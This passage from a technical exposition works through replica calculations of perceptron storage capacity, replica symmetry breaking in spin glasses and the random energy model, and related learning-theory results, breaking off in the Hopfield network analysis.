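This introduces one extra variable $k$ per overlap. The integral over the weights then splits into $N$ identical factors, one for each component of the weight vectors. Coolen (2019), in *The replica method and its applications in biomedical modelling and data analysis*, uses this method for the spherical perceptron as well. The extra variables drop out at the end, and the result is the same.

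### The largest exponent

The exponent is $N$ times a function that does not depend on $N$, and the number of overlaps, $n(n-1)/2$, stays fixed as $N$ grows. So for large $N$ the integral comes almost entirely from the overlaps that maximize the exponent. This is Laplace's method, which is rigorous for a fixed whole number $n$.

With two replicas, $\kappa = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the function to maximise is

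$$\tfrac12\log(1-q^2) + \log\Big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\arccos q}{2\pi}\Big).$$

At $q = 0$ the function equals $-1.386$. At $q = 0.9$ it is $-1.678$, because so few pairs of vectors are that similar. Its maximum is $-1.239$, at $q \approx 0.44$. So $\mathbb{E} Z^2$ behaves as $e^{-1.239N}$, while $(\mathbb{E} Z)^2 = e^{-1.386N}$. For 100 weights, $\mathbb{E} Z^2$ is roughly two million times $(\mathbb{E} Z)^2$, so $Z$ varies enormously from one training set to another.

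As in the SK model, however, $N$ goes to infinity before $n$ goes to zero. This reverses the order in the replica identity, and nothing in the calculation justifies the change. Bordelon and colleagues attach a "Bad Math Warning" to taking limits in whichever order is convenient. Loureiro lists it as one of two steps that are hard to make rigorous. The other is the continuation from whole-number $n$.

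In this problem the original order would not even work. At finite $N$ there is usually a small chance that a training set has no solution at all. Then $Z = 0$ and $\log Z = -\infty$, and any chance of this, however small, makes the average of $\log Z$ infinite too. For $n > 0$ such a training set merely contributes zero to $\mathbb{E} Z^n$. Taking $N$ to infinity first therefore removes the problem as long as these training sets become rare. (Another remedy is to start at a positive temperature, where an error reduces a factor in $Z$ without making it zero.)

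### Assuming equal overlaps

The number of overlaps to find grows from one for two replicas to 45 for ten. The calculation also has to work for values such as $n = 0.01$, where it is not clear what an $n \times n$ matrix would be. To continue, one has to guess the form of $Q$.

The simplest guess, or ansatz, is replica symmetry, as in the SK model:

$$Q_{aa} = 1, \qquad Q_{ab} = q \quad \text{for } a \neq b.$$

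Replica symmetry is still an assumption, because a symmetric function can have its maximum at a point that is not symmetric. The same assumption led to a negative entropy in Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's calculation. There is more reason to trust it here because the solution set is convex.

With this form, the determinant is easy to find. The vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ is an eigenvector of $Q$ with eigenvalue $1 + (n-1)q$, and the other $n - 1$ eigenvalues all equal $1 - q$. Multiplying them gives

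$$\det Q = (1-q)^{n-1}\,\big[1 + (n-1)q\big],$$

which for $n = 2$ is $1 - q^2$, as before.

The energetic term needs the probability that $n$ correlated Gaussian variables all exceed $\kappa$. If every pair has the same covariance $q \ge 0$, one can build them from independent standard Gaussians $t, s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$\lambda_a = \sqrt{q}\; t + \sqrt{1-q}\; s_a.$$

Each $\lambda_a$ has variance $q + (1-q) = 1$, and any two share only the term $\sqrt q\, t$, so their covariance is $q$. Once $t$ is known, the $\lambda_a$ are independent, and each exceeds $\kappa$ with probability $H\big((\kappa - \sqrt q\, t)/\sqrt{1-q}\big)$. Since $t$ and $-t$ have the same distribution, we may change the sign and write

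$$p(Q) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[H\left(\frac{\kappa + \sqrt q\, t}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)^{n}\right].$$

Physics papers usually get here by algebra, with the Gaussian identity

$$e^{b^2/2} = \mathbb{E}_t\, e^{bt},$$

known as the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation. In their version, $b$ is proportional to a sum over replicas. The square on the left couples every pair of replicas, while the exponential on the right is a product with one factor per replica. The price is an average over one extra Gaussian variable.

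Both formulas now contain $n$ as an ordinary number, not as a count of rows or integrals, so we can set it to a non-integer value such as 0.01.

### Taking $n$ to zero

For small $n$, the entropic term becomes

$$\tfrac12\log\det Q = \tfrac12\Big[n\log(1-q) + \log\Big(1 + \frac{nq}{1-q}\Big)\Big] \approx \frac n2\Big[\log(1-q) + \frac{q}{1-q}\Big].$$

In the energetic term, $H^n \approx 1 + n\log H$, so

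$$\alpha\log p(Q) \approx n\,\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t \log H\left(\frac{\kappa + \sqrt q\, t}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right).$$

Dividing by $n$ gives Gardner's result for the free entropy:

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\log Z = \underset{q}{\mathrm{extr}}\left\{\frac12\Big[\log(1-q) + \frac{q}{1-q}\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t\log H\left(\frac{\kappa + \sqrt q\, t}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)\right\},$$

where "extr" means the value at a stationary point.

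The derivation of the formula for $\mathbb{E} Z^n$ is valid only for whole $n$, so nothing yet justifies using the formula near $n = 0$. A function's values at the whole numbers do not determine its values in between. For example, adding $\sin(\pi n)$ to the exponent would leave the formula's values unchanged at $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ but would add $\pi$ to the answer.

The stationary point to take here is a minimum over $q$, whereas for $n = 2$ we looked for a maximum. Steinberg and colleagues explain that the number of independent overlaps, $n(n-1)/2$, becomes negative when $n$ lies between 0 and 1, and that this turns maxima into minima. They call it "one of the oddities of the replica approach". We can at least check the rule when there are no patterns. At $\alpha = 0$ the expression in braces is close to $q^2/4$ for small $q$ and goes to infinity as $q \to 1$, so maximising would give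 infinity. The minimum is 0, at $q = 0$, which is correct because every point on the sphere solves the problem and two random points on it are perpendicular.

### What the overlap measures

The parameter $q$ was introduced as a guess about a matrix. Lucibello and Malatesta note that its value at the stationary point is the typical overlap between two solutions drawn at random for the same training set.

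If we add one more pattern to the training set, its stability under the average of all current solutions is a Gaussian variable with variance $q$, written as $\sqrt q\, t$ in the formula. Individual solutions scatter around this value with variance $1 - q$. The function $H$ is the fraction of current solutions that also classify the new pattern correctly with the required margin. The average of $\log H$ is the logarithm of the factor by which one more pattern typically shrinks the volume.

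At $\kappa = 0$ and $q = 1/2$, for example, the argument of $H$ is simply $t$. $H(t)$ is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average of its logarithm is exactly $-1$. Each new pattern therefore typically divides the volume by $e \approx 2.7$, whereas the first pattern divided it by 2. At $q = 0.9$, the factor is about 25. The factor grows as the solutions crowd together, because a new dividing plane is more likely to miss the small remaining region altogether or to cut off most of it.

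To find $q$ for a given load, set the derivative of the expression in braces to zero. With $G$ for the standard Gaussian density, and after an integration by parts over $t$, this gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(\frac{G(u)}{H(u)}\right)^2\right], \qquad u = \frac{\kappa + \sqrt q\, t}{\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

The simplest way to solve it is to pick $q$, evaluate the average numerically and read off $\alpha$. For $\kappa = 0$ the results are:

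| Load $\alpha$ | Overlap $q$ | Angle between two typical solutions | Free entropy | Annealed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.50 | 60° | −0.69 | −0.58 |
| 1.45 | 0.80 | 37° | −1.49 | −1.00 |
| 1.70 | 0.90 | 26° | −2.08 | −1.18 |
| 1.96 | 0.99 | 8° | −4.10 | −1.36 |

The free entropy is always below the annealed value, as Jensen's inequality requires, and the gap widens quickly. The free entropy can be negative because $Z$ is a fraction of a continuous sphere. At a load of 1 the equation gives $q \approx 0.59$, compared with 0.44 in the calculation with two replicas. The two-replica value is lower because averaging $Z^2$ gives extra weight to training sets with unusually many solutions, and those solutions are more spread out.

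### The capacity

As the load grows, $q$ approaches 1 and the solution set shrinks towards a single point. The load at which $q$ reaches 1 is the capacity, $\alpha_c$. We can find it from the free entropy when $q$ is close to 1.

The argument of $H$ is then approximately $(\kappa + t)/\sqrt{1-q}$, which is very large and positive if $t > -\kappa$ and very large and negative if $t < -\kappa$. In the negative case $H$ is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. In the positive case, the Gaussian tail gives $\log H(u) \approx -u^2/2$. The expression in braces is therefore approximately

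$$\frac{1}{2(1-q)}\Big\{1 - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(t+\kappa)^2;\; t > -\kappa\big]\Big\},$$

where the notation means that only values $t > -\kappa$ contribute to the average. The terms left out grow only like $\log(1-q)$.

Everything depends on the sign of the factor in braces. If it is positive, the free entropy function rises to $+\infty$ as $q \to 1$, and its minimum is at some smaller $q$, with a finite value. If it is negative, the function falls to $-\infty$ and no finite minimum survives. The change occurs at

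$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c(\kappa)} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(t+\kappa)^2;\; t > -\kappa\big] = \int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-t^2/2}\,(t+\kappa)^2.$$

Below this load, $Z$ is exponentially small in $N$ but solutions exist. Above it, a typical training set has none. (For weights restricted to $\pm 1$, the solutions run out while $q$ is still well below 1, so one needs a different criterion.)

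At $\kappa = 0$ the integral covers half of the Gaussian, and $t^2$ has mean 1, so the result is $1/2$ and

$$\alpha_c(0) = 2.$$

A perceptron can typically store two random patterns per weight. For other margins, expanding the square and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c(\kappa)} = (1+\kappa^2)\,H(-\kappa) + \kappa\,G(\kappa).$$

At $\kappa = 1$ this is $2 \times 0.8413 + 0.2420 = 1.925$, so the capacity is about 0.52. A margin of one standard deviation thus reduces the capacity by almost three quarters. The capacity is 0.96 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.20 at a margin of 2.

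A simple construction shows that the values for large margins are reasonable. If $P < N$, one can choose $w$ so that all the stabilities are exactly $\kappa$, since this is a system of $P$ linear equations with $N$ unknowns. For random patterns, the shortest solution has $|w|^2/N \approx \kappa^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Provided this is at most 1, lengthening the vector until it reaches the sphere can only increase the stabilities. So the capacity must be at least

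$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}.$$

This gives 0.5 at $\kappa = 1$, just below the replica value of 0.52, and at $\kappa = 2$ the two numbers agree to three decimal places.

### Cover's count

There is a much stronger check for $\kappa = 0$. Benatti and colleagues point out that Thomas Cover obtained a capacity of 2 in 1965 by a geometric argument, without replicas. Cover counted how many of the $2^P$ possible labellings of $P$ points a plane through the origin can produce, assuming only that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ of them are linearly independent.

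Call this number $C(P, N)$ and add one more point. Every labelling of the old points that was possible before remains possible with at least one label for the new point. Both labels are possible if a plane through the new point itself can produce the old labelling, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(P, N-1)$ labellings of this kind. Hence

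$$C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N-1),$$

and the solution is

$$C(P, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

With four points in two dimensions, for example, this gives $2 \times (1 + 3) = 8$ of the 16 labellings.

Dividing by $2^P$ gives the probability that a random labelling is possible, which equals the probability of getting at most $N - 1$ heads in $P - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. At $P = 2N$ this is one half for every $N$, by symmetry. The change around that point becomes sharper as $N$ grows. With 100 weights, a random labelling is possible about 93% of the time at a load of 1.8 and about 9% of the time at 2.2. With 1,000 weights, failure at 1.8 and success at 2.2 are both extremely rare. In the limit the probability jumps from 1 to 0 at $\alpha = 2$, exactly as the replica calculation predicts. Cover's formula also applies to finite networks, but it does not give the margins or the distances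 between solutions.

Coolen applies the result to medical data, where the patterns are patients, the inputs are measurements such as gene activity, and the labels are outcomes. With fewer than about two patients per measurement, a weighted sum of the measurements will usually separate the two outcome groups perfectly, even if the outcomes were decided by coin tosses. With 60 measurements and 100 patients, the probability of perfect separation is about 98% by Cover's formula.

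## When replicas stop being equivalent

Replica symmetry gave the right capacity for the perceptron and an impossible entropy for the SK model. The two derivations are similar, so we need a way to tell when the assumption is safe and a replacement for when it fails. Thouless's suspicion about the equal overlaps was difficult to check at first. In November 1975 he wrote to Anderson, "Hard to argue about this when n is zero, however" (quoted in Charbonneau (2022), *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*). By July 1977 he had part of an argument and passed the problem to de Almeida, then a new graduate student. They published their result in 1978.

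### The de Almeida–Thouless test

The symmetric point, with every $q_{ab} = q$, is a stationary point of the exponent, but not necessarily the dominant one. De Almeida and Thouless moved the overlaps slightly away from it, to $q + \epsilon v_{ab}$, and calculated how the exponent changes to second order in $\epsilon$. If the change has the wrong sign for some choice of $v$, the symmetric point is unstable and cannot be the correct solution.

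There are $n(n-1)/2$ overlaps to vary, but symmetry keeps the problem small. The second derivatives take only three values, depending on whether two pairs of replicas coincide, share one replica or have none in common. As *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (2014) explains, the directions $v$ then fall into three families. One direction changes all the overlaps equally, and $n-1$ others single out individual replicas. The remaining $n(n-3)/2$, called replicon directions, leave each replica's total overlap with the others unchanged:

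$$\sum_{b \neq a} v_{ab} = 0 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

With four replicas, for example, one can raise $q_{12}$ and $q_{34}$ while lowering $q_{13}$ and $q_{24}$ by the same amount. Each replica's total overlap with the others stays the same, but the pairs are no longer equivalent. Replicon directions such as this one are the first to become unstable.

In the SK model the three second derivatives involve the averages 1, $q$ and $\mathbb{E}_z\tanh^4$. In a replicon direction these combine to $1 - 2q + \mathbb{E}_z \tanh^4$, which is the average of $(1-\tanh^2)^2$, so the symmetric solution is stable if

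$$\beta^2\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{\cosh^4(\beta\sqrt q\, z + h)}\right] \le 1,$$

where $h$ is the external field multiplied by $\beta$. The same condition follows from a simple argument about the spins. If the field on one spin changes a little, its thermal average changes by $\beta/\cosh^2$ times as much. Its couplings pass this on to the other spins with random signs, and their squares add up to about 1. The sum of the squared disturbances is therefore multiplied, at each step, by the left-hand side of the condition. If that exceeds 1, a tiny disturbance spreads through the whole magnet.

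Without a field, $q = 0$ above the transition, so the left-hand side is $\beta^2$, which is less than 1, and the solution is stable. Just below the transition the left-hand side is about $1 + \frac43(1-T)^2$, and it grows like $0.53/T$ as $T$ approaches zero. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution is thus unstable everywhere below the transition, even at temperatures where its entropy is still positive.

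A strong enough field makes the symmetric solution stable again, and the boundary in the plane of temperature and field is the de Almeida–Thouless line. Mathematicians had already proved that replica symmetry fails beyond this line. In *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, Lopatto (2026) proved that the symmetric formula is correct everywhere else, including on the line, which settled the 1978 prediction for positive fields. Lopatto also notes recent counterexamples to the analogous criterion in models where groups of more than two spins interact. The criterion can fail because it tests only small changes to the solution, and a better solution may have very different overlaps.

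The test applies to learning problems with little change. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), for example, uses it for a perceptron whose energy counts positive outputs. For Gardner's perceptron, the condition becomes

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(\frac{d^2}{du^2}\log H(u)\right)^2\right] \le 1, \qquad u = \frac{\kappa + \sqrt q\, t}{\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

At capacity $q$ tends to 1, the second derivative tends to $-1$ for $t > -\kappa$ and to 0 otherwise, and the condition reduces to

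$$\alpha_c(\kappa)\, H(-\kappa) \le 1.$$

The left-hand side is the number of patterns, per weight, whose stability is exactly $\kappa$. It cannot sensibly exceed 1, because the weights would then have to satisfy more equations than there are unknowns. At a margin of 1 the left-hand side is 0.44, and at a margin of 0 it is exactly 1, so Gardner's capacity of 2 is at the edge of stability. At a margin of $-0.5$, which tolerates small errors, the symmetric capacity is about 4.8 and the left-hand side is 1.47, so the symmetric capacity is wrong. The geometry also changes at a margin of 0. When the margin is negative, each pattern rules out less than half of the sphere, and the remaining region is no longer convex.

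### A model with two solutions

The random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980, shows what can replace replica symmetry, and it can also be solved without replicas. It has $2^N$ configurations, whose energies are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance $N/2$.

The direct solution is a matter of counting. The average number of configurations with energy near $Ne$ is roughly

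$$2^N e^{-Ne^2} = e^{N(\ln 2 - e^2)}.$$

This is exponentially large if $|e| < \sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83$ and exponentially small otherwise, so a typical sample has no energies below about $-0.83N$. Each configuration at energy $Ne$ contributes $e^{-\beta N e}$ to $Z$, and the total exponent, $\ln 2 - e^2 - \beta e$, is largest at $e = -\beta/2$. As the temperature falls, this energy drops until it hits the lowest available one at $\beta_c = 2\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 1.67$. From there on it has nowhere to go. Hence

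$$\frac1N \mathbb{E}\log Z \to \begin{cases} \ln 2 + \beta^2/4 & \beta \le \beta_c, \\ \beta\sqrt{\ln 2} & \beta > \beta_c. \end{cases}$$

Beyond $\beta_c$ the entropy per spin is zero, because only a handful of the lowest energies matter.

Derrida and Mottishaw (2020), in *One step replica symmetry breaking and overlaps between two temperatures*, carry out the replica calculation for comparison. $Z^n$ is a sum over $n$ configurations, one for each replica, and several replicas may share the same one. If $\mu$ replicas share a configuration, the average of $e^{-\beta\mu E}$ is $e^{N\beta^2\mu^2/4}$, and there are $2^N$ configurations for them to choose from. An arrangement with $r$ occupied configurations, holding $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_r$ replicas, therefore contributes

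$$\exp\left\{N\left[r\ln 2 + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\mu_i^2\right]\right\}.$$

In the symmetric solution, each replica occupies a different configuration. Then $r = n$, each $\mu_i = 1$, and dividing by $n$ gives $\ln 2 + \beta^2/4$, which is correct up to $\beta_c$. The entropy of this solution is $\ln 2 - \beta^2/4$, which reaches zero at $\beta_c$ and is $-0.31$ at $\beta = 2$. The de Almeida–Thouless test does not help, because two replicas have overlap 1 if they share a configuration and 0 otherwise, so there is no small change to test.

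Suppose instead that the replicas form $n/m$ blocks of $m$ replicas each, with one configuration per block. The exponent, divided by $n$, is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{m} + \frac{\beta^2 m}{4}.$$

Its stationary point is $m = \beta_c/\beta$, where both terms equal $\frac12\beta\sqrt{\ln 2}$ and their sum is $\beta\sqrt{\ln 2}$, the exact answer. At $\beta = 2\beta_c$, the symmetric formula gives $5\ln 2 \approx 3.47$, whereas blocks of size $m = \frac12$ give the correct $4\ln 2 \approx 2.77$.

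This stationary point is a minimum, as it was for the perceptron. Derrida and Mottishaw concede that taking the minimum "seems an unreasonable assumption". The usual defence is again that the number of free parameters is negative. Here the $r$ block sizes must add up to $n$, so $r - 1$ of them are free. Because $r = n\beta/\beta_c$, the number $r - 1$ is negative when $n$ is small. A better argument for this model starts by writing $\log Z$ as an integral in the complex plane. The minimum and the fractional block sizes then both follow from the saddle-point method.

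### Blocks smaller than one

Half a replica means nothing by itself. To see what $m$ stands for, pick two different replicas at random and ask for the probability that they are in the same block. For a given choice of the first, $m-1$ of the remaining $n-1$ replicas share its block, so the probability is

$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}.$$

If six replicas are divided into blocks of two, the probability that two different replicas share a block is $1/5$. For $n$ replicas in blocks of size $m$, this probability becomes $1 - m$ as $n$ goes to zero, which is valid only if $m$ lies between 0 and 1. When $n$ is a whole number, a block must hold between 1 and $n$ replicas, so $1 \le m \le n$. Once $n$ is less than 1, the bounds switch and the condition becomes $n \le m \le 1$. A block size below 1 makes sense only after the limit, when $m$ is no longer a number of replicas.

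One could measure the probability by letting two copies of the same sample settle independently at the same temperature and checking how often they end up in the same configuration. According to the replica calculation, the average probability is $1 - \beta_c/\beta$, which is zero at the transition, one half at half the transition temperature, and approaches 1 as the temperature goes to zero. Derrida and Gérard Toulouse confirmed this in 1985 without using replicas.

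The probability itself, $Y$, is not self-averaging. Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, give its distribution over samples, which depends only on $m$. At $m = 1/2$ the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, however large the system. $Y$ keeps varying because the gaps between the lowest few energies stay of order 1 as $N$ grows and differ from sample to sample. If the lowest energy is well separated from the rest, the copies are nearly always in that configuration and $Y$ is close to 1. If two configurations share the lowest energy and the others are far above, $Y$ is one half. These differences do not affect the free entropy at large $N$, because it divides $\log Z$ by $N$.

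Equal block sizes are still an assumption, and a small change to the model can break it. If the energies are whole numbers, exact ties are common. Derrida and Mottishaw find that replicas then reproduce the true overlap statistics only if the block sizes fluctuate and take complex values. They suggest looking for the same effect in perceptrons with weights $\pm1$, where the number of errors is also a whole number.

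### Parisi's hierarchy

Parisi did not have the random energy model to guide him, and finding the right blocks took several attempts. Charbonneau describes how Alan Bray and Michael Moore split the replicas into two groups, of $m$ and $n - m$. Their solution was stable, but it violated the requirement that $\mathbb{E}Z^n$ tend to 1 as $n$ goes to zero. André Blandin grouped the replicas in pairs in 1978. Parisi arrived at the same idea independently and extended it to blocks of any whole-number size $m$. The entropy at zero temperature shrank in proportion to $1/m$, but the energy did not change.

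Parisi showed this result on a poster in Trieste in March 1979, and someone objected that he was minimising over one parameter and maximising over the other. That led him to try $m < 1$, where both become the same kind of optimisation. This gave an energy close to the simulated value and an entropy that was only slightly negative. He recalls that the referee found the construction incomprehensible but recommended publication because the numbers were right.

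This is one-step replica symmetry breaking (RSB). Pairs of replicas in the same block have overlap $q_1$, and pairs in different blocks have a smaller overlap $q_0$. If we set $q_0 = 0$ in the SK model without a field, the free entropy is

$$\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big[1 - 2q_1 + (1-m)q_1^2\Big] + \frac1m \log \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(2\cosh(\beta\sqrt{q_1}\,z)\big)^m\Big].$$

As $m$ goes to 0, the last term becomes the average of a logarithm and we recover the symmetric formula. At zero temperature $q_1$ tends to 1, while $y = \beta m$ stays finite, as it does in the random energy model. The ground-state energy per spin is then

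$$-\min_{y}\left\{\frac y4 + \frac1y\log\big[2H(-y)\big]\right\}.$$

The symmetric value of $-0.798$ corresponds to $y \to 0$. The minimum is at $y \approx 0.82$ and gives $-0.769$. Allowing $q_0$ to be positive as well improves this to $-0.765$.

Parisi then repeated the construction inside each block. With two steps, the blocks contain smaller blocks, and there are three possible overlaps. In 1979 he worked through several steps near the transition. The algebra was painful, but he noticed that it became simpler with infinitely many steps. In that limit, called full RSB, the list of overlaps and block sizes becomes a continuous function, and the entropy is zero within numerical accuracy.

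| Solution of the SK model | Ground-state energy per spin | Entropy per spin at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetric | −0.798 | −0.16 |
| One-step RSB | −0.765 | slightly negative |
| Full RSB | −0.763 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and Sherrington's simulations gave an energy of about $-0.76$. One step of replica symmetry breaking removes more than 90% of the error in the energy, so practical calculations often stop there.

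The continuous function has the same kind of meaning as $m$. Let $x(t)$ be the probability that two copies with the same disorder have an overlap of at most $t$, averaged over samples. With replica symmetry, $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a single overlap $q$. With one-step RSB it jumps to $m$ at $q_0$ and to 1 at $q_1$, and with full RSB it also rises continuously. Parisi's formula for the SK model, in the form Lopatto uses, is

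$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z = \min_{x}\left\{\log 2 + u(0,h) - \frac{\beta^2}{2}\int_0^1 t\,x(t)\,dt\right\},$$

where the minimum covers all non-decreasing functions $x$ that end at 1. The function $u(t,s)$ starts from $u(1,s) = \log\cosh s$, and one follows it back to $t = 0$ with the equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\left[\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial s^2} + x(t)\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial s}\right)^2\right] = 0.$$

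Wherever $x(t)$ has a constant value $m$, solving this equation amounts to averaging $e^{mu}$ over a Gaussian variable, taking the logarithm and dividing by $m$. The equation repeats this operation, which the one-step formula uses once, at every level of the hierarchy. Guerra and Talagrand later proved Parisi's formula, and Panchenko proved that the overlaps form a hierarchy.

### Clusters of solutions

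Suppose the good configurations form many clusters that are far apart. Two copies in the same cluster have a large overlap, $q_1$, and two copies in different clusters have a small overlap, $q_0$. One-step RSB describes this structure. With more steps, the clusters are grouped into larger clusters. In the random energy model, each cluster is a single configuration.

For a learner, the configurations are weight vectors. Replica symmetry then means that two independently drawn solutions for the same training set almost always have the same overlap, and RSB means that they may be close together or far apart. If the loss is convex over a convex set of weights, there is nothing to separate the solutions into clusters, and the symmetric calculation is usually safe. Several common changes to the problem remove this protection:

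- A non-convex loss can have many separate valleys.
- If the weights can only be $\pm1$, there is no path of intermediate weights between two solutions. The sign of the symmetric entropy is a useful check here, as it was in the random energy model.
- A negative margin makes the set of solutions non-convex, as described above.
- Beyond capacity the learner has to give up on some patterns. Different choices of which ones to sacrifice lead to different weights with similar numbers of errors, much like the compromises in a frustrated magnet.

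The number of steps a problem needs depends on how the symmetric solution fails. *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory* (2015) reports that physicists believe the full hierarchy is necessary if the solution fails the de Almeida–Thouless test. Györgyi and Reimann worked out such a continuous solution in 2000 for a perceptron trained beyond its capacity. If the symmetric solution passes the test but gives a negative entropy, one step may be enough.

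### What efficient training can reach

A calculation with RSB gives the lowest training loss that any weights achieve, but finding those weights may take an impractically long time. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, by Andrea Montanari and Kangjie Zhou (first released in June 2026), connects the lowest loss to the difficulty of reaching it. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a multi-index model, meaning that they depend on the inputs only through a few projections, possibly with noise. The student also uses a few projections of the input, like a network with few hidden neurons, and is trained to minimise its average loss on the training set. This loss need not match the way the labels arise.

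The lowest possible loss is the subject of their conjectures, which they derive with replicas. When student and teacher each use one projection, let $r$ be their overlap. The conjecture is that the lowest average loss tends to

$$-\max_{r}\,\min_{\mu,\,c}\; F(\mu, c, r),$$

$$F(\mu,c,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r^2, rG)\big] + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\int_{r^2}^{1}\frac{dt}{c + \int_t^1\mu(s)\,ds}.$$

Here $G$ is the teacher's projection of a random input, and $c$ is a positive number. The function $f$ depends on the label and solves an equation like the one for $u$ above, with $\mu$ in place of $x$ and a starting function that comes from the loss. As in Parisi's formula, $\mu$ must be non-decreasing, but it can exceed 1 because at zero temperature it stands for $\beta x$. A second, more general conjecture covers several projections.

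The conjecture for one projection is proved for large enough loads, under conditions that include perfect recovery of the teacher with unlimited data. The solution is then replica symmetric, with $\mu = 0$. The proof combines the analysis of $F$ with other recent results on when the loss has essentially one good minimum.

The main theorems concern a version of approximate message passing (AMP), a family of iterative methods whose behaviour on large random problems follows from a few simple equations. The algorithm first iterates towards a fixed point, which gives it a weight vector inside the sphere with some overlap with the teacher. It then lengthens this vector in many small steps, each in a nearly new direction, until it reaches the sphere. Montanari and Zhou prove exactly which training and test losses this produces. For single projections, they also prove that the algorithm's value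 cannot beat the minimum of the same $F$ over a wider class of functions, in which $\mu$ may decrease as well as increase. The algorithm reaches that minimum if further conditions hold and AMP can attain the overlap $r$.

Minimizing $F$ over a wider class of functions cannot give a higher minimum. Since $F$ describes minus the loss, the algorithm's loss is at least as high as the conjectured optimum. Whether it is strictly higher depends on the form of symmetry breaking. If the best $\mu$ in the wider class is non-decreasing, the two losses are equal. If it decreases somewhere, it does not correspond to any distribution of overlaps, and the algorithm's loss is higher than the conjectured optimum.

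One can work out a case by hand in a limit that Montanari and Zhou also study, with many examples per weight and a weak signal. Among students with zero overlap with the teacher, we seek the one that maximises the correlation between the labels and $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the third Hermite polynomial, $(z^3 - 3z)/\sqrt6$. The best non-decreasing $\mu$ is a constant, which is one-step RSB, and gives a correlation of 1.657 in suitable units. In the wider class, the best $\mu$ is proportional to $t^{-3/2}$, which decreases, and gives $2\sqrt{2/3} \approx 1.633$. The algorithm therefore misses about 1.5% of the achievable correlation. With a ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, the best $\mu$ increases with $t$, so the gap disappears.

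Intuitively, the difference arises because the second stage moves gradually outwards, and it can keep improving if there are good weights at every intermediate overlap. With one-step RSB, the best solutions lie in clusters, and no two of these solutions have an overlap within a certain range. In related spin-glass models, mathematicians have used such gaps to prove that no algorithm can do better if its output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Nobody has proved this yet for the multi-index model. Montanari and Zhou expect their algorithm to be optimal among all those that run in polynomial time, but they have proved only what it can achieve.

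They also compared the predictions with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and returns to the sphere after each step. With 100 weights and 20,000 examples, the training and test results of gradient descent, averaged over 100 runs, were close to the predictions for the AMP algorithm. Both algorithms did much worse on new data than a version of AMP that uses the true model of the labels, especially when the signal was weak. Test results got worse as the student's activation became more nonlinear, because the student fitted more of the noise.

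## How much a network can store

A perceptron with real-valued weights can store up to 2 patterns per weight if the weights are chosen as well as possible. Hopfield's network computes its couplings from a fixed rule and stores far less. Hopfield estimated its limit at 0.1 to 0.2 patterns per neuron, based on simulations and a rough calculation of the noise.

### Recall in the Hopfield network

Suppose the network is exactly in the first stored pattern, $\sigma_i = \xi_i^1$. Neuron $i$ keeps its value if the field from the other neurons has the same sign as $\xi_i^1$. With Hopfield's couplings, the field times $\xi_i^1$ is

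$$\xi_i^1\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}\,\xi_j^1 \approx 1 + \frac1N\sum_{\mu=2}^{P}\sum_{j\neq i}\xi_i^1\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu\xi_j^1.$$

The 1 comes from the pattern itself, and the double sum is interference from the other patterns. This interference is a sum of about $PN$ random signs divided by $N$, so it is roughly Gaussian with variance $\alpha$. The neuron therefore flips with probability $H(1/\sqrt\alpha)$, which is 0.08% at a load of $\alpha = 0.1$.

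In a network of 10,000 neurons, that means about eight wrong neurons. To have none, $N H(1/\sqrt\alpha)$ must be small, which requires

$$P < \frac{N}{2\log N},$$

or about 540 patterns for 10,000 neurons. According to *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026), mathematicians have since proved that the network can store this many. The limit seemed to contradict Hopfield's estimate, because $1/(2\log N)$ goes to zero as the network grows. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, resolved the conflict by allowing a small fraction of errors.

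Errors complicate the estimate because each flipped neuron changes the field on all the others. Amit and colleagues handled this with replicas and three order parameters:

- $m = \frac1N\sum_i \xi_i^1\langle\sigma_i\rangle$ is the overlap with the pattern being recalled.
- $r$ is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the other patterns, divided by $\alpha$. It would be 1 if the network's state were unrelated to them.
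- $q = \frac1N\sum_i\langle\sigma_i\rangle^2$ is the Edwards–Anderson order parameter.

The average over the other patterns is a Gaussian integral, and with replica symmetry the saddle-point equations are

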